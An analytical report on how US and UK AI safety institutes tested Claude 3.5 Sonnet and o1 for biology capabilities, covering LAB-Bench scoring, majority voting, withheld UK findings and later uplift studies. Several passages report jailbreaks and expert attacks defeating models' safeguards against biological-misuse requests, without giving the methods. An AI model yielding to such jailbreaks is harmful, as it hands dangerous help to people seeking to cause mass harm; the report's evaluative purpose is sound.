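The summary does not name LAB-Bench or any of its categories. It omits that Sonnet did well on DNA and protein sequences and poorly on laboratory procedures, a contrast that matters a great deal for judging risk. It also omits Sonnet's lead over the reference models on sequence questions with tools, which is the main evidence that the new release added anything in biology.

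### How much the results can support

The multiple-choice format may have raised the models' scores, while the short period of access may have lowered them. The US institute expected that web search, access to scientific literature and programs with graphical interfaces would raise the scores. The tests left out knowledge related to weapons, so the results don't show whether the models have it. The institutes drew no conclusion about safety and planned more extensive tests after release.

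Memorised answers, a common problem with public question sets, are less of a concern here because Anthropic gives Sonnet's knowledge cutoff as April 2024, three months before LAB-Bench appeared. ProtocolQA may be an exception. Its questions alter published procedures, and a model could identify the change if the correct version was in its training data.

The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, found the results alarming. It noted that Sonnet with tools could match and at times exceed experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, and argued that this could help malicious actors manipulate pathogens or engineer harmful agents. The group saw a combination of "dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms", because publicly available jailbreaks had also defeated the model's safeguards in most cases. It compared the situation to biologists offering terrorists free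 help designing a virus, and wrote that any other industry would recall a product that failed key safety tests.

The group was right about the sequence questions and the safeguards, but its argument about biological danger goes well beyond the data. The group did not mention that Sonnet was significantly worse than the experts on cloning and laboratory procedures. Someone trying to engineer a pathogen would need those skills too, and the ability to do the laboratory work, which the institutes did not test. Weak safeguards make a model's answers easier to get without improving them. The comparison with expert biologists depends on the model being able to guide a whole project, and the results on cloning and procedures are evidence against that.

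The comparison with a product recall is also flawed because a product fails a safety test when it falls short of a standard, but the report sets no LAB-Bench score above which a model counts as dangerous.

The group made a stronger point about the limited time and resources for testing. If the institutes could get Sonnet to score slightly higher than the experts on sequence questions in a short period, determined users might get better results. The group also wanted Congress to formally authorise the US institute. The case for that holds even if the model isn't dangerous, because inconclusive results are also a reason to fund better tests.

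### Later evidence about LAB-Bench

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (June 2025), Ho and Berg, two researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, pointed out that FutureHouse had not designed LAB-Bench to measure risky dual-use capabilities. They doubted that the artificial errors in ProtocolQA resembled real mistakes. They also noted that a real attacker could look up the correct version of a public procedure, which makes it less clear what the test measures.

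Like the US institute, they considered low scores on such benchmarks more informative than high ones. On that basis, LAB-Bench was more useful in November 2024 than it is now. Sonnet's poor results on cloning and laboratory procedures were mildly reassuring, but newer models have since outscored the experts in several categories.

Laurent and colleagues, who built the benchmark, describe several compromises in its design. They used multiple-choice answers to make marking easier, put DNA sequences directly in the question when a researcher would normally open a file or search a database, and presented figures without the papers they came from. The benchmark's successor, LABBench2, has more than 1,900 tasks, with more realistic conditions and many written answers. Models' accuracy was 26 to 46 per cent lower than on the original, depending on the model and the type of task. Because the questions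 changed along with the format, this drop does not show how much of the original scores came from guessing.

Scores on the original questions have risen a lot. On FigQA, where Sonnet had been significantly worse than the experts, the expert score is 77.0 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, scored 79.7 per cent without tools and 89.0 per cent with image-processing tools, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 4.6, lists FigQA under general multimodal capabilities, meaning skill with images as well as text.

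Models have also outscored the experts on CloningScenarios. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* names Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of two models to do so. Laurent and colleagues confirm the trend but repeat the original LAB-Bench paper's warning that the human baseline for CloningScenarios has important limitations. The category also has only 33 public questions, so a narrow lead over the experts would mean little.

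The SeqQA scores show how much results can differ between set-ups. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports 93.8 per cent for ProtoPilot, the paper's own system, 87.7 per cent for ChatGPT 5.3, 85.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and only 73.7 per cent for its successor, Opus 4.6. The newer Claude model may be worse at this task, but the 11.5-point drop may also come from differences in tools or instructions.

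The US institute used 108 ProtocolQA questions, while the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* used 82. OpenAI uses a version with open-ended answers in its biology tests, including those in *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*. Scores from different reports are therefore often hard to compare, even when the benchmark has the same name.

As recently as July 2026, *EMBL AI Librarian* reported that GPT models still scored well below the experts' average of 73.2 per cent across four LAB-Bench categories. Whether models have mastered the benchmark depends on which categories are tested and whether the models can use search and other tools.

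*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, October 2026) gives a better idea of what high scores on cloning questions leave out. It gave eight AI systems 65 tasks that required complete plans for cloning experiments or the design of the DNA itself. In 50 of the tasks, the system had to write a full procedure, and a simulator checked whether it would produce the right DNA. The best system, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 30.6 per cent of attempts across all 65 tasks, weighting each task equally. On the 50 procedure tasks its rate was 27.0 per cent, though it solved 36 of them at least once in ten attempts.

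Failed plans often contained a lot of correct work. The systems could usually identify the right change to a sequence, but chose materials or steps that did not work together. A multiple-choice question about one step would not reveal this kind of mistake.

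## December 2024: the report on OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the two institutes published their report on it on 18 December. o1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. For biology, the US institute reused the five LAB-Bench categories, Python tools and scoring from November, and added two new tests. The UK institute again withheld its findings.

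As with Sonnet, the public learned of the joint testing on release day but had to wait for the results. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document released with the model, has one sentence on the testing. The institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model", but the card does not include their results.

On 17 December, before the results appeared, OpenAI began giving developers access to a newer version of o1, which it had trained further in response to feedback (OpenAI, 2024). The company wrote that this version kept the capabilities it had evaluated for the system card. The institutes make claims only about the version they tested.

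### Faulty tool calls

The technical report is not entirely clear about which version of o1 was tested. US AISI and UK AISI identify it as a version released on 5 December, but also describe it as an early version without all the mitigations planned for the public one. LAB-Bench questions are harmless, so the missing safeguards probably had little effect on the biology scores.

More seriously, o1 often had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. A model may choose the right tool and write correct code, but if the code is in the wrong format, the testers' program cannot turn it into a command.

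If a model could answer 70 per cent of a set of questions with working tools, but formatting errors ruined one attempt in five at random, it would score 56 per cent (0.70 × 0.80), plus a few points if it guessed on the ruined attempts. A reader who saw only the score could not tell that formatting errors, rather than a weakness in biology, had lowered it.

The institutes changed their instructions to the model and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. They ran all the tests and found that some faults remained, so they went back to their development tasks to reduce those faults, then ran everything again. They still thought a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. The new version of 17 December supported function calling, OpenAI's name for connecting a model to outside tools.

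The institutes did not publish how often the faults occurred. Testers can estimate this by reviewing failed attempts by hand, as METR did when it sorted 152 of GPT-4o's failures into "real", "spurious" and "tradeoff" mistakes.

In one of the report's UK software tests, a model has to complete tasks with external tools that may contain bugs. o1 succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts, against 73 per cent for its predecessor, o1-preview. The institutes do not explain the gap, but trouble with tool calls is a plausible cause. Despite its trouble with tool calls, o1 had the highest scores of any model on a set of general assistant tasks that involved browsing the web.

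### Results on the five categories

The technical report again presents the biology scores in bar charts, with no accuracy figures in the text. This is how o1 and Sonnet compared with the human experts:

| Category | o1, one answer per question | o1, most frequent of 20 answers | Sonnet in the November report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA, with tools | Weaker, but close | Not tested | Slightly better |
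| CloningScenarios, with tools | Weaker | About equal | Significantly worse |
| ProtocolQA | Weaker | Not reported | Significantly worse |
| FigQA | Weaker | Not reported | Significantly worse |
| TableQA | Similar | Not reported | Similar |

Without tools, o1 also did worse than the experts on everything except TableQA. Tools raised its SeqQA score significantly, so o1's long reasoning did not make up for being unable to run programs. On CloningScenarios, tools made only a marginal difference, as they had for Sonnet.

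With tools, Sonnet had slightly outscored the experts on sequence questions, while o1, released six weeks later, fell slightly short of them. SeqQA with tools depends heavily on working tool calls, which were the weak point of the o1 version tested, so the result does not show that o1 knew less biology. The difference between "slightly better" than the experts and "approaching" them may also be only a few percentage points.

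When the US institute repeated the original LAB-Bench procedure, the models again generally attempted fewer questions than the experts and answered a smaller share of their attempted questions correctly.

### Taking the most frequent of 20 answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different attempts because it generates text partly at random. In a test called accuracy@20, the US institute had the models answer each CloningScenarios question 20 times and counted a question as correct if the most frequent answer was right. Scored this way, o1 with tools matched the human experts.

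Repetition does not always help. The table below uses three invented multiple-choice questions about a failed loaf of bread. It assumes that the 20 answers are independent and that a tie goes to one of the leading options at random.

| Question | How often the model picks the right answer | How it spreads its wrong answers | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the loaf flat? | 60% | 40% on one option | 81% |
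| Why is the crust pale? | 40% | 60% on one option | 19% |
| Why is the crumb dense? | 40% | 20% on each of three options | 75% |

The model is equally likely to answer the crust and crumb questions correctly on a single attempt. But it gives one wrong answer about the crust more often than the right one, so taking its most common answer from 20 attempts halves its chance of being right. The same vote usually succeeds on the crumb question, where the right answer is more common than any wrong one.

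*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) states that, with enough attempts, the vote settles on the answer the model was most likely to give, whether or not it is correct. A test usually mixes questions where that answer is right with questions where it is wrong, so overall accuracy can rise, fall or change direction as the number of votes grows, according to *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026).

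*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the effect on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a difficult part of the graduate-level science set GPQA. For two small models, voting over 64 answers made a right answer less likely on 57 and 66 per cent of the questions. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34 to 37 per cent for one and 27 to 31 per cent for the other, because the gains on the remaining questions were larger. Both models are far weaker than o1, so these rates may not apply to it.

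o1's improvement implies that the right answer was already its most common one on many of the questions it sometimes got wrong, so a single attempt understated its ability. Some of those wrong answers may have come from faulty tool calls, which a vote tends to cancel out if they are random.

Voting reduces the randomness in a model's answers, but the category had only 33 questions, so o1 could have done noticeably better or worse than the experts on a larger set of similar questions.

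Accuracy@20 is more realistic than Pass@10 for many research questions, because a user can take a majority vote without knowing the right answer. Pass@10, which the institutes used for hacking, counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so it suits tasks where the user can easily check which attempt worked. The two approaches can give different results. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models produced the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 87.7 per cent of questions, but the majority vote was right on 78.4 per cent.

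Voting is harder outside a multiple-choice test. A program can tally twenty answers to a question with five options, but twenty written plans for a cloning experiment would probably all differ. Someone would have to judge which plans agreed on the important points, and a novice might be unable to do that.

The US institute did not take a vote on SeqQA because of the cost. Its 600 questions would have required 12,000 answers from each model, compared with 660 for CloningScenarios. The omission matters because o1 was already close to the experts on SeqQA with one answer per question, and a vote might have brought it level with or past them.

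### Questions without answer options

LAB-Bench's creators had raised the possibility that models reach some right answers by eliminating wrong options, without really understanding the question. To investigate, the US institute took 200 SeqQA questions and removed the options, so that the models had to supply their own answers. The questions came from five sub-categories of 40 each:

- identifying an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins
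- counting the stretches of a DNA sequence that could encode proteins of a certain size
- giving the length of the DNA that a copying reaction would produce
- giving the lengths of the fragments after enzymes cut a sequence
- giving the number of those fragments

Staff chose these sub-categories because each question has a single, unambiguous answer that a program can mark. They also read the models' responses to check that the conversion had worked. The models had Python tools in both formats.

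o1 and most of the reference models generally scored lower without the options. Some of that drop is inevitable, because a model can no longer get a question right by picking an option at random. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, use a formula that separates blind guessing from other ways of benefiting from the options. For questions with *k* options:

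extra benefit = (multiple-choice score − 1/*k*) − free-response score × (*k* − 1)/*k*

Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on four-option questions and 60 per cent on the same questions without options. The extra benefit is (0.80 − 0.25) − (0.60 × 0.75) = 0.10. Blind guessing accounts for 10 points of the 20-point drop, and the other 10 come from information in the options. The model may have ruled some of them out, or worked backwards from them to see which fitted. The text of the o1 report gives no scores for either format, so a reader cannot do this calculation precisely for o1.

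Many of o1's wrong answers were very close. It gave 380 for a length of 379, and fragment lengths of 50, 876 and 74 when the correct ones were 49, 876 and 75. Both sets of fragments add up to 1,000, so if o1 listed them in order, it found both cuts but placed each one position too far along. This looks like a counting mistake, which would mean that o1 understood most of the task, but the marking program gave the answer no more credit than a random number.

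A model that calculates 380 can correct itself if 379 is one of the options offered. The multiple-choice scores therefore overstate how often o1 would give a user exactly the right figure. The free-response scores, however, understate how much of the problem it had worked out.

Picking the nearest option is probably only part of the explanation. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 sets of questions from other fields and from general science. Among the questions a reasoning model got right with the options and wrong without them, it had chosen the closest option in only about 23 per cent. The share could well be higher on o1's sequence questions, where many answers are exact numbers and off-by-one errors were common.

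The exception was counting fragments, where o1 and several other models did about as well in both formats. The US institute suggested that answer options help little here because a model either finds the places where the enzymes cut or does not. Another reason may be that being off by one position doesn't change the count. In the example above, o1 got two of the three lengths wrong but would still have got the number of fragments right.

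The free-response format is closer to how people use a model, since they rarely supply a list of possible answers. However, these lower scores cannot be fairly compared with the human baseline, because the experts answered the multiple-choice versions and could also have ruled out options or noticed that their answers were off by one. The five sub-categories also make up only a third of SeqQA, and the institute selected them because they were easy to mark. Questions with less clear-cut answers might show a larger or smaller drop.

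### The public summary

The technical report's biology section opens with three findings: how o1 compared with the experts, how much tools and voting helped, and how removing the answer options affected performance. The summary that NIST published the same day omits most of this. Its only biology findings are that o1's performance on multiple-choice research questions was "generally comparable" to that of the best reference models, and that tools improved its performance, particularly on tasks involving DNA and protein sequences.

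Unlike the summary for Sonnet, these findings do not mention human experts. They omit the reassuring result that o1 did worse than the experts in four of the five categories when it gave one answer per question. They also omit the most worrying result, that o1 reached the expert level on CloningScenarios when the institute took the most frequent of 20 answers. The free-response test is missing too. These omissions leave a reader with little idea of how capable o1 was, though they do not consistently make it look safer or more dangerous. NIST updated the page in February 2025, but the findings still omit these results.

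Reference models help show what a new release adds. But one of the reference models for o1, the upgraded Sonnet, had been available for only six weeks. US AISI and UK AISI named only the three older models, which had been public for months, as a guide to real-world impact. Readers also need to know how good the reference models are. The November report had found that one of them could slightly outscore experts on sequence questions.

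The summary describes all the findings as preliminary and notes the trouble with tool calls. It omits the US institute's statement that, without better question sets and uplift studies, it remained uncertain what o1's biological capabilities meant for real-world risk. In the technical report, the institute also described its tools as fairly basic.

The institute held that a score at the experts' level should be followed by other kinds of test. o1's result on CloningScenarios was therefore a reason for further work in one of the three categories the institute considered most relevant to risk.

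## What the two reports left out on biology

In the biology part of each technical report, US AISI and UK AISI write only one sentence about the UK institute's results, stating that the institute "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The two public summaries repeat the sentence, and none of the four documents gives a reason. The UK institute's review of its first year had mentioned sensitive material, but only in a general remark about all the institute's results.

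The sentence shows that the UK institute had findings, so it must have run tests. Both institutes say their biology work measures how well models help with practical research tasks, so at least some of the UK tests probably had the same purpose as the American ones. The words "at this time" allowed for later publication, but the sentence was still in the Sonnet summary when NIST updated that page in March 2025.

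The wording is the same for both models, so the UK institute was probably following a general decision about biology, regardless of what the tests found. Its silence on both models is therefore not evidence of good or bad results. If it had published reassuring results for one model and nothing for the other, the omission would have been a bad sign.

### Gaps in the US results

The Sonnet report states that the US tests left out knowledge related to weapons. The biology part of the o1 report does not, so readers have to infer the omission from the list of tests.

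Refusals need not have prevented the US institute from asking riskier questions, because it had access to a "helpful-only" version of Sonnet that would probably have answered them. It used this version to mark answers in its tests of Sonnet's safeguards, since the ordinary version might have refused to read harmful material.

Neither report includes an uplift study, though both recommend them. In February 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute had said it wanted to run such studies in "key domains". Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink write in *Long-Form Tasks*, a post on the UK institute's website, that the institute had since run several. They don't give the results or say which models the participants used. They say participants sometimes get weeks to complete a task, which would be hard to fit into a limited period of access before release. The joint reports don't give the length of that period.

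Neither report gives a threshold at which a biology result would cause concern. The closest thing is the US institute's rule that a score at the experts' level calls for other kinds of test, but a harmless model could also reach that score. Readers therefore have to supply their own threshold, as the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* does when it describes Sonnet's biology results as "significant shortcomings".

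Biology is the only field in either report with no scores in the text, so readers have to estimate them from bar charts. By contrast, the US institute printed a table for the software tests on Sonnet, with averages to three decimal places and their standard errors.

The biology parts also contain no findings from expert probing, though both summaries list it among the institutes' methods. US staff read records of the models' work, but the reports describe this as a way to find faults in the set-up and to explain scores.

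### The experts from other agencies

NIST credits experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with helping the US institute test o1 on biology, and specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with helping test it on hacking. The Sonnet summary mentions no outside agencies. The change may reflect the new TRAINS taskforce, which included both agencies that helped with biology.

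In the hacking part of the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI write that outside experts joined the institute's own specialists in reading transcripts, which are records of each step a model took on a task. The outside experts then gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were, and on what the models' strengths and limitations might mean for real-world work of concern. The report does not include those opinions.

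The technical report's biology section mentions neither agency, so readers don't learn how the agencies' experts took part. They may have advised on the questions, read transcripts or worked with the model directly, and each would give a different kind of evidence. Someone who had spent days questioning o1 would probably have a view on whether it was dangerous, but an adviser who helped set up the Python tools might not.

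This omission matters because the judgement of experienced outsiders is one of the few things that could have reduced the US institute's uncertainty about real-world risk without a laboratory study.

### What readers can work out about hacking

The UK institute was far more open about hacking than about biology in the same two reports. It described nine areas of skill and named the three it had not tested. It rated the difficulty of its tasks on a scale from no skill to the skills of a well-resourced state, where an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. It also gave short descriptions of six tasks.

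| | UK institute on hacking | US institute on biology | UK institute on biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the main test | 47 tasks | 1,166 questions | Not given |
| Source | 15 public tasks, 32 private | All public | Not given |
| Human comparison | Experience a person would need for each task | Experts' scores on the same questions | Not given |
| Scores in the text | Yes | No | No |
| Expert probing | Three tasks, for Sonnet only | None reported | Not given |

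Sonnet solved 36 per cent of the apprentice-level tasks at least once in ten attempts, compared with 29 per cent for the best reference model. The report also gives the number of tasks at this level, which was 14. Sonnet therefore solved five and the reference model four, so the seven-point lead comes from a single task. The standard error of Sonnet's score is about 13 points:

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 14) ≈ 0.13

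The new model was not measurably better than the old one at this level. Sonnet did much better at the level below, solving 90 per cent of 29 tasks meant for beginners with technical skills but no security training.

The probing results show where Sonnet got stuck. In one hard task with three security flaws, it consistently found two of them but showed no sign of being able to complete the core of the task, even with extra hints. In another, it failed to write working code after the tester had given it the right strategy and an outline of the program. Similar findings on biology would help a reader judge how much a novice could achieve with its help, since the novice would have to get the model past such obstacles.

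Published figures also let readers catch mistakes. The o1 report gives o1's score on apprentice-level tasks as 46 per cent in its opening list of findings and 36 per cent in the results, and NIST's summary uses the lower figure. The results section lists 13 tasks, but if each counts as either solved or unsolved, a score of 36 per cent is impossible, because four solved tasks would be 31 per cent and five would be 38. In the Sonnet report, the best reference model's average on the US software tests is 48 per cent in the text and 46.2 per cent in the table.

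These slips are small, and none changes the overall picture. But *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) identifies this kind of outside scrutiny as one of the benefits of publication. Outsiders can partly check the US biology results, because LAB-Bench is public and anyone with access to the released models can rerun the questions, but they have no means of checking the UK findings.

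The UK institute published its hacking scores without releasing its private tasks. Readers could use the number of tasks, the difficulty ratings and a few examples to interpret the results.

### Biological requests in the safeguards tests

In a separate part of the Sonnet report on safeguards, both institutes tested the model with harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set. The US institute divided its results into three categories: cybercrime, other illegal activities, and a combined category for chemical weapons, biological weapons and drugs. Variants of public jailbreaks led Sonnet to comply with most harmful requests in all three. The combined category does not show how the model handled biology alone, since it might have refused requests about pathogens more often than requests about drugs, or the reverse. The UK institute used requests from the same three categories but pooled the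 results.

These figures also don't make up for the missing tests of weapons-related knowledge. For harmful biological requests, the UK institute recorded whether Sonnet complied but did not score the accuracy of its answers. The US institute had a language model rate how helpful the answers were without giving it correct answers to compare them with, so a confident but wrong answer could have received a high rating. Neither these ratings nor the LAB-Bench scores reliably show whether Sonnet's answers to these requests were correct.

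The o1 report has no section on safeguards. Because the tested version lacked some of the planned protections, a test of its refusals might have shown little about the public model.

### The UK institute's petunia test

At about the same time, UK AISI published biology scores for the released version of the same Sonnet model in a post on long-form tasks. It lists the post between the two joint reports, so the post probably appeared between 19 November and 18 December 2024. Pencharz and colleagues wanted a cheaper substitute for uplift studies. In their test, a model writes full instructions for a scientific task that would take an expert several hours to plan.

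In the published example, which is harmless, the model has to explain how to genetically modify a petunia to resist a pesticide while preventing the change from spreading to other plants. A second language model grades the plan from 0 to 10, using a list of requirements written by experts. To reach each grade, a plan must meet every requirement for the grades below it. A plan that scores 5 or more counts as "feasible", meaning that it has every essential component. The grader marks each plan ten times, and the institute uses the median.

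By this measure, 61 per cent of Sonnet's plans were feasible, the second-highest share among the models tested. OpenAI's o1-preview came first with 86 per cent. The institute also tested the models with web search or a selection of relevant papers. The papers improved Sonnet's results considerably, but extra information made no significant difference to o1-preview.

Human experts checked a small sample of the plans that the grader had called feasible and lowered the grades of more than 70 per cent of them, often because a plan left one component unspecified. If the same proportion of Sonnet's feasible plans fell below the threshold, about 18 per cent of all its plans would still pass (0.61 × 0.30). The real figure may well be higher, because a plan can lose a point or two and remain feasible.

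The institute had no expert baseline for this test, so the scores don't show whether Sonnet wrote better plans than a biologist would. Pencharz and colleagues also doubted that written plans were a good guide to success in a laboratory, where much of the work is finding out why an experiment failed.

The post does narrow down the possible reasons why the UK institute left its biology scores out of the joint reports. In the post, the institute published biology scores for a named model, and in the joint reports it published hacking scores from pre-release access, so neither the subject nor the terms of access seems enough to explain the omission. The content of the withheld tests is a more likely reason, since the post's test involved a petunia, which poses little danger. But developers may have set special terms for biology, and neither joint report settles the question.

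### Withheld findings and tests that may not exist

In two cases, the reports clearly left out work that had been done. The UK institute tested both models on biology but withheld its findings. Experts from two US agencies helped with the o1 tests, but no account of their views was published. For the other omissions, it is unclear from the reports whether anyone ran the missing tests.

The Sonnet report's statement about weapons-related knowledge applies to "the evaluations presented here", so it does not rule out other US tests. A full programme of classified biology tests probably did not exist by then, because the plan that President Biden had ordered in October was not due until May 2025. Individual agencies could still have run their own tests.

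The UK institute had ways to test models beyond multiple-choice questions. Its withheld findings could include results from expert probing, or from the direct tests it had been developing with government experts since at least May 2024.

The biology testing may also have been more modest. In the hacking part of the o1 report, the UK institute wrote that it had lacked the time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities, and that manual probing would have given it more insight. If its biologists had the same short period of access, they may have relied mainly on automated tests too. Under the institute's tiered approach, a lack of expert probing could mean either that staff had found nothing new in the quick tests or that they had run out of time.

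UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later said that in 2024 models first matched its experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions. Both joint reports are from that year, but the models that matched the experts could equally be the unnamed ones from the May exercise.

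## 2025: the UK institute reports biology as a trend across models

In December 2025, a year after the joint report on o1, the UK AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute wrote that it had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, but that the speed of progress had convinced it that the public needed them too. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency and better public understanding as the report's main aims.

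The institute had tested more than 30 systems by then. The report covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025 and shows how scores changed, whereas the institute's May 2024 results had covered five unnamed models at a single point in time. The chemistry and biology part does not name any models, but its charts plot each result by the model's release date, so a reader could guess a few of the names.

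The main tests are two private sets of open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. In a separate test, models must give advice about problems shown in images.

| Test | Human expert score | Best models compared with experts | When a model first did better |
|---|---|---|---|
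| Biology, over 280 questions | 38% | Up to 60% higher | Early 2024 |
| Chemistry, over 280 questions | 48% | Higher, no figure in the text | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Troubleshooting questions from both sets | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Almost 90% higher in biology | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | No figure in the text | Second quarter of 2025, on two tasks |

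### What "60 per cent" means

The report's headline on biology is that models first reached the expert baseline on open-ended questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60 per cent. That figure is relative to the experts' own score, which was only 38 per cent:

0.38 × 1.6 ≈ 0.61

The best model therefore scored about 61 per cent, 23 percentage points more than the experts. In 2022 models were 40 per cent below the baseline, which is a score of about 23 per cent.

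The same lead in percentage points looks larger as a relative figure when the baseline is low. On the chemistry questions, where experts scored 48 per cent, a model that scored 61 per cent would be only 27 per cent ahead. On biology troubleshooting, where experts scored 44 per cent, the lead of almost 90 per cent corresponds to a model score of about 83 per cent.

With 280 questions, the standard error of a 61 per cent score is about three points, so luck with the questions cannot explain a 23-point gap. The expert baseline is harder to judge. UK AISI used people with PhDs in relevant subjects "or equivalent professionals", such as someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may have spent little time in a laboratory. The report does not give the number of experts or the mix of backgrounds.

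For some models released before 2025, the institute tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date. If a company released a model in March 2024 and improved it in August, the August version's score could appear under March. The institute points out that this may make progress look slower than it was. It could also make models appear to have overtaken the experts earlier than they did.

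### Protocols and troubleshooting

The institute had models write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for three tasks, which it identifies only as bacteriology, virology and chemistry. It graded the protocols on the ten-point scale from its petunia test, where a score of 5 or more counts as feasible. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute reports that they now outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols.

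Human experts had lowered most of the grades they checked in the petunia test, so it was unclear how far anyone could trust the scale. The institute has since confirmed in a laboratory that some of the newer protocols are feasible. This is much better evidence than a grade from another language model, but the report does not say how many protocols were tried, how many failed or how skilled the people following them were. Their skill matters because a trained scientist can fill a gap in a protocol without noticing it, even one that might hold up a novice for a week.

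Models had mixed results in designing plasmids, rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could now always retrieve the right sequences from a database when the institute supplied the reference codes, and they were getting better at finding them without the codes. But they struggled to complete a whole design because of errors such as joining the pieces in the wrong order. UK AISI still suggests that AI might cut this work from weeks to days, which may be true for a specialist who can spot the errors.

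Every leading model the institute tested in 2025 did better than the experts on written troubleshooting questions. Models took longer to improve on the image questions, which imitate a novice's request for help and include, for example, a photograph of bacterial colonies in a dish or an instrument reading. Until shortly before mid-2025, their answers to these questions were far worse than the advice a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could give.

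### Novices

The institute also tested whether people without a scientific background could write feasible protocols for viral recovery, the production of a virus from its genetic material. Some used leading models, and others used only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. The report does not give the success rates. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, the result would imply about 34 per cent with a model:

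- odds with the internet alone: 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.11
- odds with a model: 0.11 × 4.7 ≈ 0.52
- chance of success with a model: 0.52 / 1.52 ≈ 0.34

If half of the internet group had succeeded, about 82 per cent of the group using a model would have too. The gain is large in both cases, but the participants only had to write instructions, not carry them out.

The report has two sentences on laboratory work itself and gives no numbers. In the institute's internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The first finding does not show uplift, because the report gives no success rate for a comparison group. The second could arise because persistent people may both ask more questions and finish more experiments. The institute wrote that it aimed to publish more of these results.

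### What the institute withheld

UK AISI states that it withheld the details of its high-risk tests "to prevent misuse". It gave no reason for withholding such details in the joint reports. It says it did not label the models because the report is meant to show broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers.

The report also includes only some of the institute's results. It omits those from tests of other capabilities relevant to chemical and biological misuse, and from assessments against the companies' own risk thresholds. The AI Security Institute shares findings directly with companies, British officials and allied governments, according to its *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

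The institute published more detail on safeguards. Unlike the joint report on Sonnet, the *Trends Report* gives separate figures for biological misuse, from tests of two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get round the first model's safeguards with a publicly known method, and more than seven hours to develop a new method for the second. The attacks then worked on 98 and 89 per cent of requests respectively. The institute cautions that these rates do not show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

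### The 2024 date and the joint reports

The institute reports that a model first beat experts on its biology questions in early 2024 and on troubleshooting in mid-2024. This does not necessarily contradict the joint reports published in November and December 2024, which found that Sonnet and o1 scored below experts in most LAB-Bench categories, including ProtocolQA, which tests troubleshooting.

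Most importantly, the expert baselines come from different questions. Experts scored 38 per cent on the UK institute's biology set and 77 per cent on FigQA, the LAB-Bench category about figures, so a model that scored 61 per cent would be far ahead of experts on the first and far behind them on the second. The UK questions are about knowledge and written advice, which suits a model trained on a large amount of text. Much of LAB-Bench requires precise work on sequences or careful reading of a chart, and the models of 2024 were weaker at both.

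The answer format probably matters less. LAB-Bench is multiple choice, while the UK questions require written answers. Most models scored lower when the US institute removed the options from a set of sequence questions, so written answers are not inherently easier for models. They could still improve a model's ranking against experts if the experts' scores drop even more without the options. Written answers also take more judgment to grade, and UK AISI acknowledges that it is still working on ways to check its automated graders.

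Another test shows how much a model's results can depend on the choice of questions. The non-profit SecureBio and several partners created a test of difficult questions, written by virologists, about problems in virology experiments. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own areas. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the subject of the first joint report, scored 33.6 per cent. The same model did significantly worse than experts at troubleshooting on ProtocolQA.

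Someone who read only the joint reports would not have learned this, or that models were already ahead of experts on the UK institute's own questions and starting to write feasible protocols at about that time. The later results make Sonnet's low score on ProtocolQA less reassuring. The score showed that Sonnet was weak at finding errors planted in published procedures, but perhaps little about the quality of its advice on a failed experiment.

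The UK institute may not have had all of these results in November 2024. It tested later versions of some older models, so some of the results plotted under 2024 may come from 2025.

### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Better scores on questions don't show whether a model helps anyone do laboratory work. Both joint reports had called for laboratory uplift studies, but few existed. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), because they thought an untrained person's main obstacle in biology is often a lack of skill rather than knowledge. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier laboratory studies, including the UK institute's, as rare and either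 very small (ten people or fewer) or limited to short tasks.

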